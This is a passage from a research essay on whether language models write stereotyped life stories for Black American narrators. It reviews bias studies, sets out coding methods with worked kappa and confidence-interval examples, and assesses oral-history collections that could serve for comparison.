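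Aich, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Vernacular?*, studied the effect of specifying a dialect in the prompt. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, for their beliefs about the police, marijuana, racism, Black Lives Matter and affirmative action, and told them to answer only in African American English. Some of the models made up anecdotes and relatives to support their answers. Some prompts also contained transcripts of Black speakers giving their opinions on YouTube. The models' opinions then often moved towards the speakers', but the stereotyped language remained even though the transcripts contained none.

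Aich and colleagues don't count the stereotypes, which include exaggerated spellings such as "dey" and "fo sho" as well as ideas about Black people, such as an assumed fondness for marijuana. Their questions are also likely to draw answers about race. But the study suggests that asking for the dialect can also produce a whole social identity, which Dunlap and McCoy's bland tweets gave no sign of. The invented details weren't always the expected ones. GPT-4o, for example, made up a cousin who is a police officer and does his best for the community.

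### Tests of newer models

Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover newer models, but few of these studies involve a Black American's upbringing.

In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2025) had three models write stories of up to ten sentences about characters of different races, set in 87 kinds of place. Another model then listed each character's main traits. One association they found was between Black characters and "successful entrepreneur", which looks like evidence against the stock story. The stories with two characters were also so consistently positive that Pan and colleagues wrote extra prompts to get stories about difficulties and conflict.

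The entrepreneur result is weaker than it sounds. Pan and colleagues treat a trait as distinctive of a group if it is more common there than in the group where it is rarest, and the differences among the groups are statistically significant. In a hypothetical sample with equal-sized groups, if 50 Black, 80 white and 20 Asian characters were successful entrepreneurs, the trait would count as distinctive of Black characters even though more white characters had it. A story about a successful entrepreneur could also begin in a poor neighborhood.

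Two studies from late 2026 disagree about whether race still affects what models produce. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) assigned personas to versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Nemotron and recorded how each persona would feel about news headlines. In 80 of 92 comparisons, the models gave Black personas more negative feelings, such as anger, fear and exhaustion, than white personas. This differs from the upbeat tone of the interviews, but a reaction to a headline, unlike a life story, has no ending in which the speaker can triumph.

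*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), by contrast, found no racial disparity in open-weight models' decisions about treating pain. According to the paper, the simplest explanation is that training has removed the most direct form of this bias, at least in short tasks with clean cues and a limited set of answers. The paper calls the null result "a statement about a task, not about the models". Writing a life story of several thousand words is a very different task, with no correct answer and hundreds of small choices about what to include.

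Researchers have audited stories written by recent models, but mostly for other stereotypes. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) found more agency in bedtime stories for sons and more warmth and closeness in those for daughters. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) deals with age. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) varies the language and culture of children's stories, following earlier work in which non-Western children got more traditional themes. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) covers ethnicity, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, but its stories are about occupations.

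As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether the leading models still produce the stock story when they write as Black American narrators.

### Which parts of the plot have turned up elsewhere

Hardship, resilience and sameness have the broadest support. Different teams found them using different models and prompts, so they are unlikely to be the product of one method. The studies agree much less on the kind of hardship, which is a low-income childhood in Fraser and Kiritchenko's backstories, township life in the South African stories, and racism in ChatGPT's self-descriptions. A general tendency to give Black characters something to overcome would fit all of these results, and the poor and fatherless childhood may be only one version of it.

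Absent fathers also appear in one other study, by McKenna and Tshuma, but its characters weren't American. Support for the street violence pattern is only indirect and comes from pictures that were meant to look suspicious.

Only Dunlap and McCoy report stories of escape through sport or the military. There is also some evidence against a special link between sport and race. In the ChatGPT descriptions from *Marked Personas*, "basketball" marked men in general and "sports" marked white people, but neither word marked Black people. Fraser and Kiritchenko's models did give Black people some of their lowest status ratings in pictures with a basketball, which links basketball to low status rather than to escape.

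None of the other studies reports military service as a pattern, but most of them had little chance of finding one. A 30-word text rarely describes a career, and a character who has just received a school certificate hasn't had time to enlist.

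## How does a reader establish that a story is stereotyped?

To show that a set of stories is stereotyped, readers have to work out what the stories contain, and someone then has to argue that the pattern is a stereotype. The first step has a fairly standard procedure of labelling passages of text, which social scientists call coding. The second step requires comparing the stories with other stories and with real accounts.

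Dunlap and McCoy picked ten interviews per model at random, which is a good first step because it kept them from choosing the most lurid ones. The later steps are to write a codebook, have at least two people apply it separately, and count the results.

### From open reading to a codebook

Readers start without a list of themes, because someone looking for absent fathers will probably find a few and may not notice that half the narrators sing in a choir.

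*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how developers handle code written by AI, shows how this stage can work. Two researchers separately read a random sample of 100 written answers and listed the recurring ideas. They compared lists, sorted the ideas into shared categories, and wrote a description and decision rules for each category. After that, they applied the categories to the remaining answers.

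A reader can better estimate how common each theme is by counting it in stories that nobody used to draw up the list of themes. Some themes stand out in the stories used to make the list partly by luck, so they look more common there than they really are. Dunlap and McCoy could have done this count in their 2,970 unread interviews.

A good codebook also covers passages that resemble a theme but don't qualify. Mayukha, Guzman and colleagues (2024), in *I want to lift my people up*, studied how 70 middle-aged Americans, nearly all of whom identified as African American, brought up race when telling their life stories. Their manual described each theme, gave rules for including and excluding passages, and printed examples of both. Entries for two parts of the stock narrative might look like this:

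| | Absent father | Escape through sport |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The father took no regular part in raising the narrator for most of their childhood. | Sport gets the narrator out of poverty or danger, or the narrator is counting on it to do so. |
| Mark "yes" | He left, was in prison, or lived elsewhere and rarely visited. | The narrator wins a scholarship or a professional contract, or says that practice kept them away from gangs. |
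| Mark "no" | The story never mentions a father, or he died (record each of these separately). | The narrator plays, watches or coaches for pleasure. |
| Borderline case | The father works nights and sleeps through the day. Mark "no", because he lives at home and supports the family, unless the narrator says he took no part in raising them. | The narrator loved basketball, played every Saturday and became an electrician. Mark "no", because the sport changed nothing about where the narrator ended up. |

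Changing any of these rules would change the count. Fathers who died have their own label because a man who died of a heart attack doesn't fit the stereotype of a father who deserts his family. McKenna and Tshuma combined fathers who had died with fathers who had left in their finding about South African characters, so readers can't tell how many had left. Stories that never mention a father also have their own label, because the narrator may have had an attentive one.

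Readers also need an "unclear" option for lines such as the one about the father who "wasn't always around". They would use it too for the GPT-4o-mini narrator who calls basketball "an escape", unless the rest of the interview showed what the narrator was escaping.

The codebook should also include codes for details that contradict the stereotype, such as an involved father, a comfortable childhood, or a career that begins with an ordinary job application. Without these codes, a reader would leave the whole row blank for a story with these details, and the review would record only stereotyped ones.

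### Reading without knowing the source

Readers who know that a story came from a model, or that the prompt specified a Black narrator, may see what they expect to see. Researchers therefore try to hide from coders any information they plan to compare with the themes later. In *Narratives About COVID Challenges in Mexican American Couples*, for instance, the coders didn't know the participants' scores on any of the study's questionnaires. Researchers reviewing generated life stories would hide the name of the model, the race given in the prompt and, if they included real interviews, which ones were real.

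It is hard to hide the source of a story from readers. Even if someone shuffles the stories, removes file names and replaces phrases such as "as a Black man" with a neutral placeholder, the text will still contain clues. In the stories about ageing examined in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur, so anyone who read many of them would soon recognise Gemini's. Transcripts of real people are even easier to spot, because speakers hesitate, repeat themselves and answer questions. Researchers can check how well the sources were hidden by asking readers to guess the source of each story and reporting how often they were right.

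Blinding works better when every story is generated and only the race in the prompt varies. This comparison would also show whether the racial label matters, so it deserves the most care.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose that two readers have each marked 100 stories for an absent father, with these invented results:

| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 60 | 15 | 75 |
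| First reader: no | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 75 stories, but they would often agree by chance because both say "yes" most of the time. If their marks were unrelated, both would say "yes" in 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5 percent of cases and "no" in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5 percent, for a total of 60 percent agreement.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers' agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, which here gives (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. A kappa of 0.375 is low by any of the usual standards, but researchers use labels such as "fair" and "moderate" differently, so the number is more informative than the label.

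The two readers' totals, 75 and 70, are close, but the readers disagree about 25 individual stories. The final count could be anywhere from 60 to 85, depending on how they settle those disagreements.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be misleadingly low when nearly every story has the theme. Suppose two readers check 100 stories for an absent father. Both find one in 90 stories, and they split on the other ten, with each reader alone finding an absent father in five. They agree on 90 percent of the stories, but chance agreement is 90.5 percent, so kappa is about −0.05. The readers may be excellent, but the sample had almost no stories with a father present for them to recognise.

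*Narratives About COVID Challenges* deals with this by reporting an adjusted kappa for its yes-or-no themes. With two possible answers, the adjusted kappa is one less than twice the observed agreement, so it would be 0.80 for the near-universal theme and 0.50 for the table above. Its weakness is that it ignores how often each reader says "yes". Printing all four numbers in the table avoids the argument over which kappa to use. It also helps to mix in stories where the theme should be rarer, so that readers have to distinguish stories with the theme from stories without it.

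### Settling disputes and reporting the results

Readers should calculate their agreement before they discuss the stories, because discussion will make them agree more. They can then settle the disputed stories in several ways. The coders in *Narratives About COVID Challenges* discussed each discrepancy and brought in an expert when they couldn't resolve it. Mayukha and colleagues averaged the two readers' marks, so a passage that only one reader marked counted as half. Averaging the invented numbers above would give 72.5 stories with an absent father.

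Mayukha and colleagues also worked in eight batches, checked agreement on each one, and revised the manual as they went. This catches vague definitions early. Because the rules change along the way, readers should then apply the final version to the first batches.

Not all researchers accept this emphasis on agreement. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of computer-security staff, follows the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke in treating coding as interpretation that depends on who is doing it. Two readers who see different things in a story may then both be right, and the study deliberately reports no agreement score. This is a reasonable way to explore how a story works, such as how a hard-working mother makes a missing father seem more blameworthy. But "many of the stories" is a claim about quantity, and another reader should be able to check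 it. Even *From Chasing Ghosts* has an appendix defining the words it uses for how often a theme came up.

Counting can also correct an impression left by close reading, such as the impression that older characters are helpless. *Despite her age* reports that older characters kept receiving help, sometimes from relatives who made decisions for them, but a count showed that they often solved the main problem themselves. The older protagonist solved it in 46 percent of stories about older people, and the younger protagonist solved it in 57 percent of stories about younger people, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

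A report on life stories should state how many of each model's stories contain each theme, and how many stories were read. It should also describe some exceptions. If eight of ten narrators had no father at home, readers will want to know what the other two said about their fathers.

### What ten stories can establish

A 95 percent confidence interval shows how rough an estimate from ten random stories is. The method for calculating it produces a range that contains the true rate about 95 times in 100.

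The simplest formula fails with small samples. For a theme in 8 of 10 stories it gives an upper limit of 105 percent, and for a theme in none of them it gives a range of exactly zero. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. If *p* is the proportion found, *n* the number of stories and *z* is 1.96, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 8 of 10, this comes to (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or about 49 to 94 percent.

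| Stories with the theme | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 28 percent |
| 8 of 10 | 49 to 94 percent |
| 80 of 100 | 71 to 87 percent |

If a theme appears in eight of ten stories, it is very unlikely to be rare in the model's stories, and if it appears in none, it is very unlikely to be in most of them. But ten stories are too few to distinguish a theme that appears in half of the model's stories from one that appears in nearly all of them. Dunlap and McCoy calculated uncertainty intervals for the grammar but not for the themes.

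Comparisons between groups need even more stories. Suppose an absent father appears in 8 of 10 stories with Black narrators and 4 of 10 with white narrators. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that wide would still turn up by chance about one time in six. If the counts were 80 and 40 out of 100 each, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

Pooling the 30 interviews narrows the range somewhat. A theme that appears in 24 of the 30 has an interval of 63 to 90 percent, but that interval describes an even mixture of three models, which nobody uses. Pooling would also hide a model that behaved differently from the other two.

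The Wilson interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample of stories. It doesn't account for readers' mistakes or for the different stories a slightly different prompt might have produced. In the invented example with 100 stories, settling the disputes differently could change the count by 25 stories, while the interval for 80 of 100 is only 16 points wide. In a review of at least that size, a clearer codebook may improve the estimate more than another hundred stories would.

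### "Stereotyped" is harder to agree on than a theme

Researchers can also skip the themes and ask readers whether each text is stereotyped. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Data Caricatures*, using web text that companies use to train models. Three native speakers of AAE who had studied linguistics or language technology judged whether each text contained features of the dialect, whether a native speaker had probably written it, and whether it gave a stereotypical or harmful picture of AAE or its speakers.

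Three readers who all spoke the dialect agreed well about the dialect, with an average kappa of 0.747 between pairs of readers, and fairly well about whether the writer was a native speaker, at 0.619. They agreed about stereotypes no more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of −0.021.

The study's design partly explains the low agreement. Deas and colleagues wanted each reader's own view, so they deliberately didn't define "stereotype" in detail. The question also combined "stereotypical" with "harmful", though a text can be one without the other. Readers answered it only for texts that they thought a person had written and that contained AAE, so each pair of readers could be compared on an average of only about 14 texts. With so few, chance alone could shift kappa by several tenths. The texts were also web fragments, many of them rap lyrics, so readers might agree more about a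 complete life story.

Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any estimate of the share of "stereotyped" stories if it relies on one person's judgement. A line about a mother at the post office may seem clichéd to one reader and remind another of her own mother.

Concrete themes avoid much of this disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether a story is offensive can still agree that the father left when the narrator was six. The agreement scores from Mayukha and colleagues also suggest this, though different pairs of readers handled different themes. Kappa was 0.78 for passages in which speakers identified themselves as Black and 0.71 for vivid memories of encountering racism. It was lower for two themes that required more interpretation, at 0.56 for passages that reflected on race and 0.54 for a sense of belonging to a supportive community.

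A list of concrete facts can miss how a story is told. *Despite her age* takes its title from a generated sentence that praises an older woman's ambition while treating it as surprising. Researchers who recorded only her age and her new career would count the story as positive. The equivalent in a Black narrator's story might be a college degree that surprises all the neighbors. Researchers can often turn this kind of observation into a checkable question, such as whether anyone in the story expresses surprise at the narrator's success, but someone has to read the stories closely first to think of the question.

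### Who does the reading

A reader's background affects what they notice. Mayukha and colleagues used four researchers as readers, among them a young Black woman from a Dominican family in the Bronx and a white man in his late sixties who grew up in a segregated city. They described these backgrounds in the paper and discussed how their experiences shaped what stood out to them. This lets others consider what the group might have missed, though it can't remove a reader's assumptions.

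At least some of the readers who assess stories about Black Americans should be Black Americans. They are more likely to notice a wrong detail, such as an inaccurate description of a Baptist service, or to see that a supposed sign of hardship is normal for many families. For example, a child whose grandmother and uncles helped to raise him may not have felt that anybody was missing.

One Black reader can't establish for everyone else that a story is stereotyped. The readers in *Data Caricatures* shared a dialect and had similar training, but they still saw stereotypes in different places. Deas and colleagues say that their three readers may not represent AAE speakers in general. It would be better to recruit several readers who differ in age, region and class, and to publish each person's marks. If readers from poor neighbourhoods object to different passages than readers from suburbs do,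 averaging their answers would hide that difference.

### Can a model do the reading?

People need weeks to read 1,000 life stories twice, so researchers may want to use a model instead. *Despite her age* used Claude Opus 5.5 for part of its analysis. Claude recorded each protagonist's age, who solved the main problem and who helped, without being told which model had written the story or what age the prompt had specified. Models are best suited to concrete questions like these, but the team didn't check Claude's answers against those of human readers.

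In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) compared 46 models with experienced human coders on 150 invented interviews with refugees. Several models matched the human coders when given a fixed codebook and clear instructions. The models' results varied more when a speaker expressed a need indirectly. KoboToolbox, which ran the test, offers AI coding in its own software. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the interviews from the researchers' outlines, so the findings may apply better to generated life stories than to recorded ones.

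Models have been worse at choosing themes than at applying themes that people have chosen. In work by Jennings and colleagues that Marston and colleagues review, GPT-4o applied a human codebook to medical-education transcripts with an average kappa of 0.71. When GPT-4 created its own codes, people judged 42 percent of them unreasonable. The same review lists typical errors, such as applying a label because a prominent word appears. A model making this mistake might label the father absent in "Daddy was gone by five every morning", when he had left for work.

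Small models did poorly at analyzing the interviews closest to this subject. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, had two Llama models find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived violent injuries. Three Black women had already coded the interviews and found 11 main themes. Before any grouping, the models produced about 3,000 codes on average, and only a tenth resembled anything the women had written. Software did the matching, so some of the rest may have been valid ideas that the women hadn't considered. Zhu and colleagues also found that the models' safety guardrails caused "substantial narrative erasure", meaning that parts of the men's accounts disappeared from the analysis. The larger model had only 8 billion parameters, and current models would probably do much better.

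A summary can leave out the same kind of material. For *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Melanie Subbiah and colleagues had three small open models summarise passages from 154 recorded life-story interviews, in which Black and white Americans described the main chapters of their lives. The passages averaged about 3,500 words. Each model summarised every passage five times, using five to seven sentences each time to explain how the person found meaning in life.

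Three psychology students, one of them a doctoral student, then read eight of the interviews in full, two each with Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They rated summaries written by models that had not been told the speaker's race. The students marked racial stereotypes only in summaries of the Black speakers. On a scale where 1 would mean that every rater saw a stereotype in every summary, the average scores for those speakers were 0.21 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.08 for Llama-3.2-3B.

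Those figures rest on few ratings, since only four of the speakers were Black and two or three students rated each interview. If the students rated one summary per model for each interview, which fits the published averages, a score of 0.21 means students ticked the box twice, and 0.08 means one student ticked it once. The students also knew each speaker's race, so they may have been more willing to call a phrase a racial stereotype when the speaker was Black. Across all the rating questions, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.44. They marked gender stereotypes more often, mostly in summaries of men.

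The written comments are more useful than the scores. One Black speaker had talked about growing up in Black communities with few good experiences of white people, and a summary described this as "hatred for white people". The students also repeatedly noticed that summaries left out or barely mentioned painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death, and another summary mentioned a father's murder only in passing. A woman had talked at length about being molested as a child, but the summary didn't mention it. The students had wrongly assumed that the summaries covered the whole interview, but omissions were still common after Subbiah and colleagues removed the comments affected by this mistake.

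This error is serious for a study of stock narratives. If a researcher had a model summarise real interviews and then counted themes in the summaries, they would undercount loss and violence in real lives, and the generated stories would seem to exaggerate hardship more than they do. A model that codes themes should therefore read the complete text.

Mistakes do the most damage when they depend on who is speaking. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) tested whether models' coding errors were related to the characteristics of the people interviewed, and found that in many cases they were. Random errors tend to even out in a large sample, but these don't. In an invented example, suppose the father is absent in 30 percent of stories about Black narrators and 30 percent of those about white narrators. A model reading the stories catches every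 absent father but also wrongly reports one in 15 percent of the remaining stories about Black narrators and 5 percent of those about white narrators. It will report rates of 40.5 and 33.5 percent, a seven-point racial gap caused entirely by its own errors.

Hiding the narrator's race from the model would reduce this risk, but names, places and dialect could still reveal it. To measure the remaining risk, researchers can have people code a random sample of stories from each racial group, then compare the model's error rates between the groups. An overall agreement score could be high even if most of the errors were in the Black narrators' stories.

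## What do recorded life stories of Black Americans contain?

Researchers could compare the models' stories with several large collections of interviews, but none is a random sample of Black Americans. People were included because they lived in a particular neighbourhood, volunteered, knew the interviewer or had become successful, and each of these routes favours some kinds of life over others. Interviewers also asked about different things in different collections.

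### Conversations collected for their grammar

CORAAL, the corpus that Dunlap and McCoy used, is the easiest collection to obtain. Its recordings and transcripts are free to download for research (Kendall and Farrington, 2023). ORAAL, the project that publishes the corpus, also runs a website where anyone can search the transcripts for a word or phrase.

The corpus combines eight sets of interviews, which linguists made for different purposes over half a century. The Online Resources for African American Language Project gives these details:

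| Place | Years of recording | Main speakers | How linguists found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | Mainly 1966 | 40 | From a city survey that recruited families through elementary schools |
| Washington | 1968–69 | 68 | From a dialect study that concentrated on young people |
| Princeville, North Carolina | 2003–04 | 16 | From a larger local project, to balance age and gender |
| Lower East Side, New York | 2008–09 | 10 | From a doctoral student's interviews |
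| Washington | 2015–17 | 48 | Through friends of friends, to fill places by age and class |
| Rochester, New York | 2016–17 | 14 | From a doctoral student's interviews |
| Atlanta | 2017 | 13 | From one circle of friends, many of whom had moved to the city |
| Valdosta, Georgia | 2017 and 2019 | 12 | Mostly people close to the interviewer |

Dunlap and McCoy give the speakers' years of birth as 1890 to 2005. *CORAAL User Guide* (Kendall and Farrington, 2018) gives that range for the Washington interviews alone. The oldest speaker in the Detroit set, which was added to the corpus in 2023, was born in 1887.

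For several of the sets, the linguists looked for people to fill a grid of ages, genders and sometimes classes. This makes the corpus more varied than a handful of volunteers would, but its proportions don't reflect any real population. In the later Washington set, for example, 27 of the 48 speakers are lower-middle or upper-middle class because the interviewers looked for people in those groups.

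The class labels are rough, too. In the later Washington set, the fieldworkers estimated each person's class from what they knew of the person and the community. Ralph Fasold, who led the 1968 Washington study, used a points system based on occupation, house type and neighbourhood. In an interview for *The Detroit Dialect Study*, by Farrington, Cullinan and colleagues, he said he was ashamed that his team had assigned women their husbands' class. Some of those women had been to college and married working-class men.

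In the older Washington interviews, 38 of the 68 speakers were under 19, which limits the life stories they could tell. A teenager can talk about a father who left, but can't look back on twenty years in the army or explain why they came home to mentor the neighbourhood's children. Researchers who compare whole plots would have to exclude these speakers or also ask the model to play teenagers.

### What the interviewers asked

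Kendall and Farrington list typical topics for four of the eight sets. In 1968, interviewers in Washington asked about games, school and favourite films. Later interviewers there asked about life in the city, the speaker's neighbourhood, schooling and work. The topics in Princeville included Hurricane Floyd, which flooded much of the town in 1999, and those in Rochester included the local accent. Parents and money aren't on any of these lists, though either could easily come up in a conversation about school or work.

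Fights and danger aren't on the lists either, but interviewers may still have asked about them. William Labov, whose New York research in the 1960s became the model for the sociolinguistic interview, famously asked people whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed. People who are reliving a narrow escape tend to forget the tape recorder and speak more naturally. An article about Labov's narratives takes its title from the question: *Were You Ever in a Situation Where You Were in Serious Danger*.

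CORAAL's older interviews are the most likely to include it. Kendall and Farrington describe the 1968 Washington interviews as Labovian in style, and Farrington and colleagues say that the Detroit questionnaire followed Labov's. The published topics are only examples of what interviewers asked, so they don't settle whether these interviews include it. A researcher could check by searching the interviewers' lines in the transcripts for words such as "fight", "killed" and "danger".

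Whether interviewers asked about near-death experiences would affect any count of violence. If a man describes a stabbing because an interviewer asks whether he has ever nearly died, the transcript contains violence that he might not have mentioned otherwise. Dunlap and McCoy's prompt didn't contain such a question. A fair comparison would record whether the speaker or the interviewer introduced each subject. More broadly, Cukor-Avila (2022) writes in *Is the sociolinguistic interview a useful tool for gathering data* that linguists use the term "sociolinguistic interview" for many different approaches, and that the choice of approach can substantially affect the data.

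### Jacks, television and a grandmother's house

Much of the talk in these interviews is about everyday things. In a 1968 CORAAL interview from Washington, a girl in the upper-working-class group spent about six minutes explaining jacks, tag, hide and go seek, a circle game called Around the Mulberry Bush and several other games, as the interviewer kept asking for the rules. A boy in the middle-class group told his interviewer that he and his friends made up a lot of their games. In Detroit, another CORAAL speaker named baseball as his favourite and added "football sometimes". He was naming pastimes, and nothing in his answer suggests that he saw sport as a way to escape his circumstances.

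A boy in the lower-working-class group in Washington told a CORAAL interviewer that he lived in the city's Southeast but sometimes stayed at his grandmother's. He said he had no white friends because no white boys lived nearby. The remark about his grandmother doesn't show who lived in his own home, though a reader who expects broken homes might read too much into it. Nearly fifty years later, a working-class woman in the same city began her CORAAL interview by establishing which side of town she lived on. She had no settled name for her area, but she could walk across the street and be in Maryland.

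Fasold's other recordings from 1968 cover a similar range of topics, whether or not they are part of CORAAL. Cataloguers indexed the Library of Congress' *Conversation with 24 year old black male, Washington, DC* (1968) under pets, teachers, practical jokes, dog training and dogfighting. The headings for the library's *Conversation with 11 year old black female, Washington, DC* (1968) include jump rope rhymes, kickball and Monopoly. We can't tell from these headings what either speaker left out, but few people inventing a Black life story would think to include practical jokes.

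Software that counts words can give a false picture of interviews like these. When the interviewer asked the girl who played jacks about television, she described robberies, police and shootings, all from the science-fiction series *The Invaders*. She then summarised a *Peyton Place* plot about who a baby's parents were. A program searching for crime and family trouble might find both in her interview, though she had said nothing about her own neighbourhood or parents.

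In Detroit, fieldworkers had everyone they interviewed, Black or white, read aloud a passage about a boy who goes out for the basketball team. CORAAL includes only the conversations, but researchers can request the full recordings from another archive. Searching those recordings for mentions of basketball would be misleading, because the passage is in every interview.

CORAAL also has information about families that speakers may never have mentioned. According to Kendall and Farrington's guide, the files accompanying the transcripts have columns for both parents' birthplaces and occupations, and for notes about guardians other than the parents. Some entries are missing, and a father's occupation doesn't show whether he lived at home. But where the information exists, a researcher can check whether a speaker who never mentions their father grew up without one.

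### Lives told in chapters

Another collection is closer to what Dunlap and McCoy asked the models for. For the Foley Longitudinal Study of Adulthood, the psychologist Dan McAdams and his colleagues at Northwestern University interviewed 163 Americans, about 43 percent of them Black, and repeated the interviews each year for nine years between 2008 and 2017. According to *Whose Story Gets Told?*, they asked participants to imagine their life as a book or novel, describe its main chapters, and give a plot summary. Participants spoke almost 90 percent of the words in this part of the interview.

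McAdams's *The Life Story Interview* begins by warning participants that "The story is selective" and asking them to focus on a few key scenes, characters and ideas. It then asks for a high point, a low point, a turning point, and a good and a bad memory from childhood. Anyone who answers all these questions will describe something painful, whatever their race. The interview's chapters question is therefore a better match for a prompt that mentions neither triumph nor suffering.

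Access to these interviews is restricted. Subbiah and colleagues had to reach an agreement about privacy and data use, ran only open models on secure hardware, and could not publish long excerpts. These limits protect people who spoke about abuse, addiction and deaths in the family, but they also make it hard for outsiders to check a count of themes.

The participants also had a lot in common. They lived in the Chicago area, and nearly two-thirds were women. They were in their mid-fifties when the study began, so they were already adults when crack cocaine spread through American cities in the 1980s. They had volunteered to talk about themselves year after year, which many people with chaotic or very private lives would not do.

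### What psychologists have found in them

Mayukha and colleagues, whose coding manual appeared in the previous section, probably used the Black participants from this study. Their 70 interviews match 43 percent of 163, and McAdams had worked with them. Interviewers hadn't prompted the participants to talk about race, so the researchers used a keyword search to find scenes in which it came up. They found 460, an average of between six and seven per person.

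Each person's story contained between one and 17 scenes about race. Some people talked about race throughout, while others mentioned it once in an interview that lasted hours. The themes of these scenes included being part of a caring community, Black cultural identity, multiculturalism and encounters with racism. Much of what these speakers said about being Black was not about suffering.

A keyword search finds only scenes that contain the chosen words, so it could miss one in which a woman remembers a shop assistant following her around but doesn't say it was because of her race. The study also covers only scenes about race, so it can't show how often the same people talked about an absent father, a good job or a happy marriage.

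Other studies of life stories use more abstract themes than those in the stock narrative. *A continuous opening of life* analysed how 143 adults, 40 percent of them Black, talked about ageing at around 60 and again at around 64. Its themes included agency, communion (a sense of connection with others), closure and self-actualisation. A woman might show communion by describing her church, her daughters or the people she worked with at a bank. These themes help psychologists study how people make sense of their lives, but they don't measure how many speakers grew up poor.

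The best-known of these abstract themes is redemption. In a redemption story, a bad experience leads to something good, such as when a man loses his job and then finds work he loves. According to Northwestern University's *Thinking of your life as a novel* (2015), McAdams's team found this theme more often among adults who cared about the well-being of future generations, which psychologists call generativity. Adults with better mental health also told more redemptive stories.

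The team was surprised to find that the Black participants were more generative than the white participants and told more strongly redemptive stories. McAdams tentatively suggested that the central place of the church in Black communities might be part of the reason. This is plausible, since sermons and testimonies often describe deliverance from suffering.

This finding makes the stock narrative harder to dismiss, because hardship followed by success and mentoring is a redemption story with a generative ending. Real Black narrators seem to use that form too, and on average more than white narrators do. But the form doesn't determine the events, so the bad experience could be a divorce at 45 and the good one a degree at 50. The stock narrative also starts with deprivation, whereas in McAdams's fuller account, the redemptive stories that highly generative Americans tell typically start with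 an early advantage, such as a talent or a loving family. The child then notices that other people are less fortunate.

The result also comes from a single study of one age group. The researchers note in the Association for Psychological Science's *Societally-Engaged Adults See Their Lives as Redemption Stories*, another account of the same research, that the link between generativity and redemption still needs testing in other places and cultures. Volunteers for a long study of adult life may already be unusually generative. An interview that asks for a low point and then a turning point also makes it easy for people to connect the two.

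Many of the Foley stories don't follow an upward path. Subbiah and colleagues mention one man who did well at school before he fell into addiction, partly because of his family. They don't give his race. A model that summarised his interview described his whole life as one of addiction, which obscured his early success.

### Achievers, relatives and people who stayed

Oral history projects have collected thousands more accounts from Black Americans. Moeller, Davis and colleagues (2024) note that these projects commonly find volunteers through community networks and that linguists have made little use of most of the recordings. Four collections are especially relevant here.

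The HistoryMakers, which Julieanna Richardson founded in Chicago in 1999, has filmed interviews with more than 3,000 Black Americans. Its interviewers usually ask about the person's parents and grandparents first, then about childhood, education and career, so an interview that doesn't mention a father is more informative there than in CORAAL. Many university libraries subscribe to the digital archive, and the Library of Congress keeps a copy of the collection.

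The project selects people for their accomplishments, so nearly every story ends in success. A researcher who used the collection as a sample of Black lives would conclude that most Black Americans become judges, scientists, executives and artists. The collection is much better suited to studying how successful people explain their success. The project sorts its interviewees into about fifteen fields, and sport and the military are only two of them.

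One of its interviewees, in 2001, was Barack Obama, then an Illinois state senator. Several details of his life fit the stock narrative. His father left when he was small, he loved basketball, and he worked as a community organiser in Chicago. But he grew up mostly in Honolulu, partly with white grandparents, attended a private school, and didn't need basketball to escape his surroundings. His life story is a good test case for a codebook, because a reader who marks only isolated details could mistake it for the stock narrative.

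StoryCorps Griot, which started in 2007, invited Black Americans to record a conversation of about 40 minutes, usually with a relative or friend. Participants chose their own questions, often with help from a list of suggestions. Copies of the recordings went to the Library of Congress and the Smithsonian's museum of African American history.

The two people usually know each other well, so they can leave a lot unsaid. A daughter interviewing her mother doesn't need to ask where her grandfather was, and her mother doesn't need to explain the neighbourhood. People also tend to bring someone they love to a recording booth, so estranged fathers and sons are probably less common there than in the population. For both reasons, a low count of absent fathers in this collection would be hard to interpret.

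Duke University's Behind the Veil project recorded more than 1,200 interviews in the 1990s with people who remembered segregation in the South. Graduate students conducted most of them, and Duke's library has put recordings online. Interviewees described farm work, teaching, churches, Black-owned businesses and the threat of white violence. Many of them grew up on farms or in small towns, whereas the stereotype of a hard Black childhood is set on a city street with drug dealers.

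The project's interviewers worked in Southern communities and mainly looked for older residents, so they were more likely to meet people who had stayed or returned than people who had settled in Chicago or Detroit. They also asked about segregation, so the prominence of racism in the interviews partly reflects the project's purpose.

### When the interviewer changes the story

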